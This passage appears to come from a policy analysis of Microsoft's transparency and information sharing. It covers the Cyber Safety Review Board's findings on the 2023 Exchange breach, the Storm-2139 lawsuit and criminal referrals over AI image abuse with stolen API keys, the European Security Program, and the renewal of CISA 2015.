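Commercial interest matters most when the facts are embarrassing to Microsoft, and those facts include a serious security failure. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Board found that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate.

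The Board also criticized what Microsoft had told the public. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft wrote that the hackers had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It had not found a crash dump that contained the key. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it would. Microsoft had therefore known for about three months that its account of the breach was wrong when it published its transparency principle in February 2024.

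Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. By then Microsoft had expanded a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, and tied part of senior executives' pay to security.

The State Department discovered the breach in detailed logs that Microsoft then included only in a more expensive license. Microsoft later agreed to give more customers such logs at no extra cost.

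The Board's findings show that Microsoft left a false statement uncorrected until an outside body with access to the facts pressed it to make a correction. The findings concern a breach of Microsoft's own systems and are not evidence that the company has hidden cases of AI misuse. No outside body with that kind of access oversees the AI principles, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

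## Sharing with governments: the Storm-2139 referrals and policy proposals

Microsoft's best-documented case of giving governments evidence of AI misuse is that of Storm-2139, a network that used stolen API keys to make abusive images with AI services from Microsoft and other companies. In March 2025, eight months after discovering the network, Microsoft referred it to law enforcement agencies in the United States and Britain and to Europol, the EU's police agency. Microsoft has since cited the case when asking governments for closer partnerships with industry, but it does not appear to have reported any arrests or convictions.

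### From stolen keys to a lawsuit

In May 2025, Microsoft recounted how its AI incident team had learned in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. They belonged to customers of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling access to OpenAI's models, and the customers had left them exposed on a public platform. According to Microsoft, some members of the network behind the abuse built tools for misusing AI services, others adapted and supplied them, often for payment, and users made thousands of images with them.

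Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which pursues cybercriminals through civil lawsuits and referrals to police, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It filed the suit on December 19, 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), and the filings became public on January 10, 2025. By then the judge had authorized Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada, the unit's assistant general counsel, expected the site to yield evidence about who ran the network and how it made money.

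Most of the suspects lived outside the United States. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction partly because the organizations that run .org and .net are based there. A US court has little power over someone in Iran, but it can take away a web address that an American organization controls.

In response to the seizure, some members of the network emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). On February 27, 2025, Microsoft filed the amended complaint, which named four alleged developers and suppliers of the tools. They appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

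### The criminal referrals

A civil lawsuit can shut down a website or win damages, but only a government can prosecute. Microsoft therefore prepared criminal referrals, which give evidence to police or prosecutors and ask them to consider a case. It had identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but kept their names private to avoid interfering with possible investigations. It also dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect in case prosecutors brought charges, but kept the right to sue again.

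In March 2025 Microsoft sent what it called extensive referrals to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol's cybercrime center. In May it was still referring other people to law enforcement.

The agencies on this list could not easily reach everyone involved. Microsoft alleged that six people had provided the network's infrastructure. Three appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and the other three were in Illinois, Austria and the United Kingdom. For those beyond the agencies' reach, losing the website and being publicly named may be the only consequences.

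Eight months is a long time between discovery and referral, but the delay probably did little harm on Microsoft's own service because the company revoked the stolen access upon finding it. Microsoft may also have spoken to police informally before March.

The delay could have mattered more for other AI providers. Microsoft alleged that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google API keys, and that two others had tools for using several companies' AI services. The notification principle covers this kind of situation. In its public posts about the case, Microsoft does not mention warning Google or the other providers, though it may have done so privately. Those providers could have learned of the threat from the court filings in early 2025, months after Microsoft discovered it.

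### What happened afterwards

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the Digital Crimes Unit's major cases through June 2026 and labels four of them as AI abuse. Storm-2139 appears there under the name FizzDogg.

| Case | Date on the list | Role of AI | Government involvement Microsoft has reported | Arrests or convictions on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1152 | September 2023 | Helped create fraudulent Microsoft accounts on a large scale | None on the list | None |
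| Storm-2139 | December 2024 | Made abusive images | Referrals to US and British agencies and Europol | None |
| RaccoonO365 | September 2025 | Powered an add-on for phishing kits | Investigations with "global partners" | Arrests in Nigeria, December 2025 |
| RedVDS | January 2026 | Helped fraudsters choose targets and impersonate people | Joint work with US, British and German law enforcement and Europol | None |

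Microsoft reports convictions when they occur. In a phishing case not labeled as AI-related, it noted that an Egyptian court had sentenced members of a group to two to three years in prison. The absence of a similar report for Storm-2139 suggests that there had been no convictions by mid-2026, but this is fairly weak evidence because criminal investigations are slow and often secret. It is also unclear whether the Virginia court has issued a final judgment, so Microsoft's claims about the defendants remain allegations.

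The RedVDS operation is a better example of a close partnership than Storm-2139. RedVDS rented out virtual computers that criminals used for fraud, which caused about $70 million in reported losses in the US alone. Microsoft worked with the authorities during the operation itself and reported taking the service's marketplaces and customer portals offline.

### Lessons for policymakers

Microsoft drew six lessons from Storm-2139 in the version of its 2025 Digital Defense Report written for governments:

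- AI abuse is real and global, so governments should regulate now.
- Civil lawsuits can dismantle criminals' infrastructure.
- Cross-border cases call for joint task forces and shared intelligence.
- Governments should invest in tools for detecting AI-generated abuse and tracing its source.
- The law should cover people who create, distribute or use malicious AI tools.
- Government and industry should coordinate their efforts.

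The case is good evidence for the lesson about tracing, because the metadata Microsoft attaches to images made with its AI helped investigators trace the source of many of the images. It is weaker evidence that lawsuits work. The network lost its website and its members quarreled, but Microsoft has not published figures on whether the abuse declined, although it did report that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% in the Storm-1152 case.

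The argument for joint task forces is plausible, since the alleged infrastructure providers appeared to live in six countries or territories. But Microsoft bases this argument on its own international referrals, and the public does not know whether the agencies that received them struggled to coordinate or even opened investigations.

The regulations Microsoft proposed here would apply to people who make, spread or use malicious tools. The six lessons include no proposal for a law requiring AI providers to report misuse to the authorities or to one another.

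### What Microsoft asks of governments

Microsoft wants governments to formalize and expand their partnerships with industry, especially on AI abuse. Its other main requests concern hacking by states, with or without AI. It argues that better defenses alone will not deter politically motivated attacks, so governments must also impose consequences on the attackers' sponsors.

Microsoft wants governments to publicly name the states responsible for cyberattacks more often and through a more uniform process. It wants them to combine what companies know with evidence from intelligence agencies, which may have intercepted messages or human sources that connect a hacking group to a particular ministry. It also wants each statement to specify whether the attack violated international law or norms.

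Microsoft wants states to impose harsher consequences for more serious attacks. Its examples include economic measures, diplomatic sanctions and the release of selected classified information. It argues that different threat actors will respond to different penalties.

Microsoft also asks governments to prohibit companies from hacking back against state attackers. It warns that private retaliation could cause unintended escalation and harm, for instance if a company attacked a hospital server that the state attackers had taken over. Microsoft's own seizures of criminal websites are consistent with this position because a court authorizes them in advance.

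Some of Microsoft's requests would benefit the company directly. It wants states to treat commercial cloud services as international critical infrastructure that is off-limits to their hackers. This would protect both the hospitals and governments that rely on the cloud and one of Microsoft's largest businesses. Microsoft also wants a permanent United Nations forum on cybersecurity that includes companies and can issue guidance without every member state's consent.

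Microsoft asks more of governments on attribution than it offers in return. It says industry can support public attributions, but it does not promise particular kinds of evidence or set a deadline for providing it.

### The European Security Program

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a program for sharing more intelligence with European governments. The program is free for all 27 European Union members, countries in the process of joining, members of the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom, Monaco and the Vatican. The company also promised to invest in cybersecurity capacity and to expand its partnerships against cybercriminals.

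The European Security Program partly extends Microsoft's older Government Security Program, which, according to Techzine's *Microsoft launches free European Security Program*, already provided threat intelligence, reports on cybercrime, updates on state actors and information about software vulnerabilities. The main changes appear to be a larger flow of intelligence and more emphasis on AI.

Microsoft's term "AI-based" describes how the company produces the intelligence, which need not be about AI misuse. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft's Free Cyber Security Support to European Governments*, reported that Microsoft would use AI to give each government tailored insights in real time. A ministry could, for example, receive an AI-generated warning about an ordinary phishing campaign.

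The program also addresses attackers' use of AI. Jackson described it as a response to threats such as deepfakes, and said Microsoft had seen hackers use AI to research targets, carry out social engineering and find vulnerabilities. But The Record's *Microsoft makes a 'proactive investment' in EU cybersecurity* reported that the company had given no details about the AI features. It is also unclear how many governments have joined and how much of what they receive concerns AI misuse.

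### The US information-sharing law

In the United States, much private sharing of threat intelligence relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law doesn't require companies to share, but it shields them from lawsuits over sharing technical information about cyber threats if they follow its rules, such as removing personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat. It also exempts companies from antitrust law when they share such information with each other, and generally stops regulators from using what a company shares to take action against its lawful activities.

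The law was written before generative AI became widespread and fits some AI misuse better than others. A stolen API key or the address of a server controlling malware would probably qualify as threat information. A chatbot account that writes propaganda might not, because it attacks no computer system. The protection for sharing with the federal government mainly covers information sent through the Department of Homeland Security, so it may not apply to a referral sent straight to the FBI. It does not seem to cover evidence given to British police or Europol.

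Congress let CISA 2015 expire briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, then passed a stopgap bill in September 2026 that prevented another lapse at the end of that month, according to The IT Nerd (*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Bureaucracy Times counts two lapses so far (*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026.

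Companies can still share information during a lapse, but their lawyers have more reason to object. Industry groups and federal cyber officials have warned that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing and disrupt real-time exchanges with the government.

Major business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities are among the industries seeking protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says a long-term renewal must include a provision on speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) described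 the result as a deadlock.

A long-term renewal would fit Microsoft's general support for sharing, but it is unclear whether the company has endorsed one, and the business groups' campaign does not show whether it has. It is also unclear whether Microsoft supports the US information-sharing center for AI threats that the White House proposed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

### Objections to sharing with governments

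Evidence given to the state may include private data, and a mistake in it can do more harm than a mistake in a notice to another AI provider, because police might search someone's home where a provider might close an account. Microsoft took some care in the Storm-2139 court filings, leaving out the abusive images and the prompts behind them, and it declined to name the celebrities depicted. It has not described what the criminal referrals contained, and they may have needed such material to be useful.

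The US Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from volunteering the contents of customers' communications to the government, except in cases such as emergencies or protecting the company's own service. Police and courts also have to test the evidence before anyone is convicted. These safeguards make referrals reasonable in serious cases, but outsiders could better judge the practice if Microsoft published how many referrals it makes.

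European governments have a different reason for caution, since the new program could make them more dependent on an American company. Microsoft launched it at a time of tension between Europe and the United States. BornCity's *Microsoft launches "European Security Program"* described it as part of an effort to keep government customers. A ministry that relied heavily on the program would be in trouble if Microsoft withdrew it or if Washington pressured the company.

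Governments can limit this risk by using the program alongside their own agencies and other security companies. A country whose ministries already run on Microsoft's software would have little reason to refuse free intelligence, because Microsoft can see attacks on those systems that others cannot. But governments should be especially careful to have other sources on flaws in Microsoft's own products, because the company was slow to correct its account of the 2023 email breach.

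Microsoft also has to choose which governments to help. Its European program has a published list of eligible countries, which is fairer than granting favors case by case, but it does not guarantee that every country receives equally useful intelligence. In its 2025 report for governments, Microsoft profiled hacking by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, all rivals of the United States. A government not allied with the United States could reasonably wonder whether Microsoft would warn it about an American operation.

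Microsoft can't share everything with every government. Telling a government about its own hackers would help them escape, and Microsoft has already restricted some companies' access to information about software flaws because of similar concerns. Sending a suspect's name to a state with harsh punishments could also be wrong, even if he is guilty. These are good reasons to withhold some information from some governments, but they don't explain how Microsoft decides what to share with whom. It could publish its criteria without exposing any operation.

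The broadest objection is that voluntary sharing can replace mandatory reporting. The IT Nerd quoted Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, saying the United States had "placed a bet" on the voluntary model. McConnell supports that model and argues that short-term renewals undermine it. But a voluntary system lets each company stay silent when disclosure would embarrass it or help a competitor.

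Microsoft recognizes that governments are moving from voluntary guidelines to enforceable rules, including rules on reporting incidents promptly. It does not oppose regulation in general, but warns that inconsistent requirements in different countries can raise costs and even reduce security. This concern is fair, because a security team that has to file several different reports during an attack has less time to stop it.

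Existing reporting laws also leave gaps on AI misuse. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, for example, requires many important organizations to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, but it mostly covers incidents that disrupt or damage an organization's own services or harm others through them. A spy who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails may cause no such incident at the chatbot company.

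A narrow legal duty could close part of this gap. It could require AI providers to report confirmed misuse by state hackers, or misuse that causes serious harm, on a single form and by a fixed deadline. Companies could still share weaker leads voluntarily, with legal protection. If the duty covered large-scale sexual image abuse, it would probably have applied to Storm-2139 and given outsiders a standard for judging whether eight months was too long.
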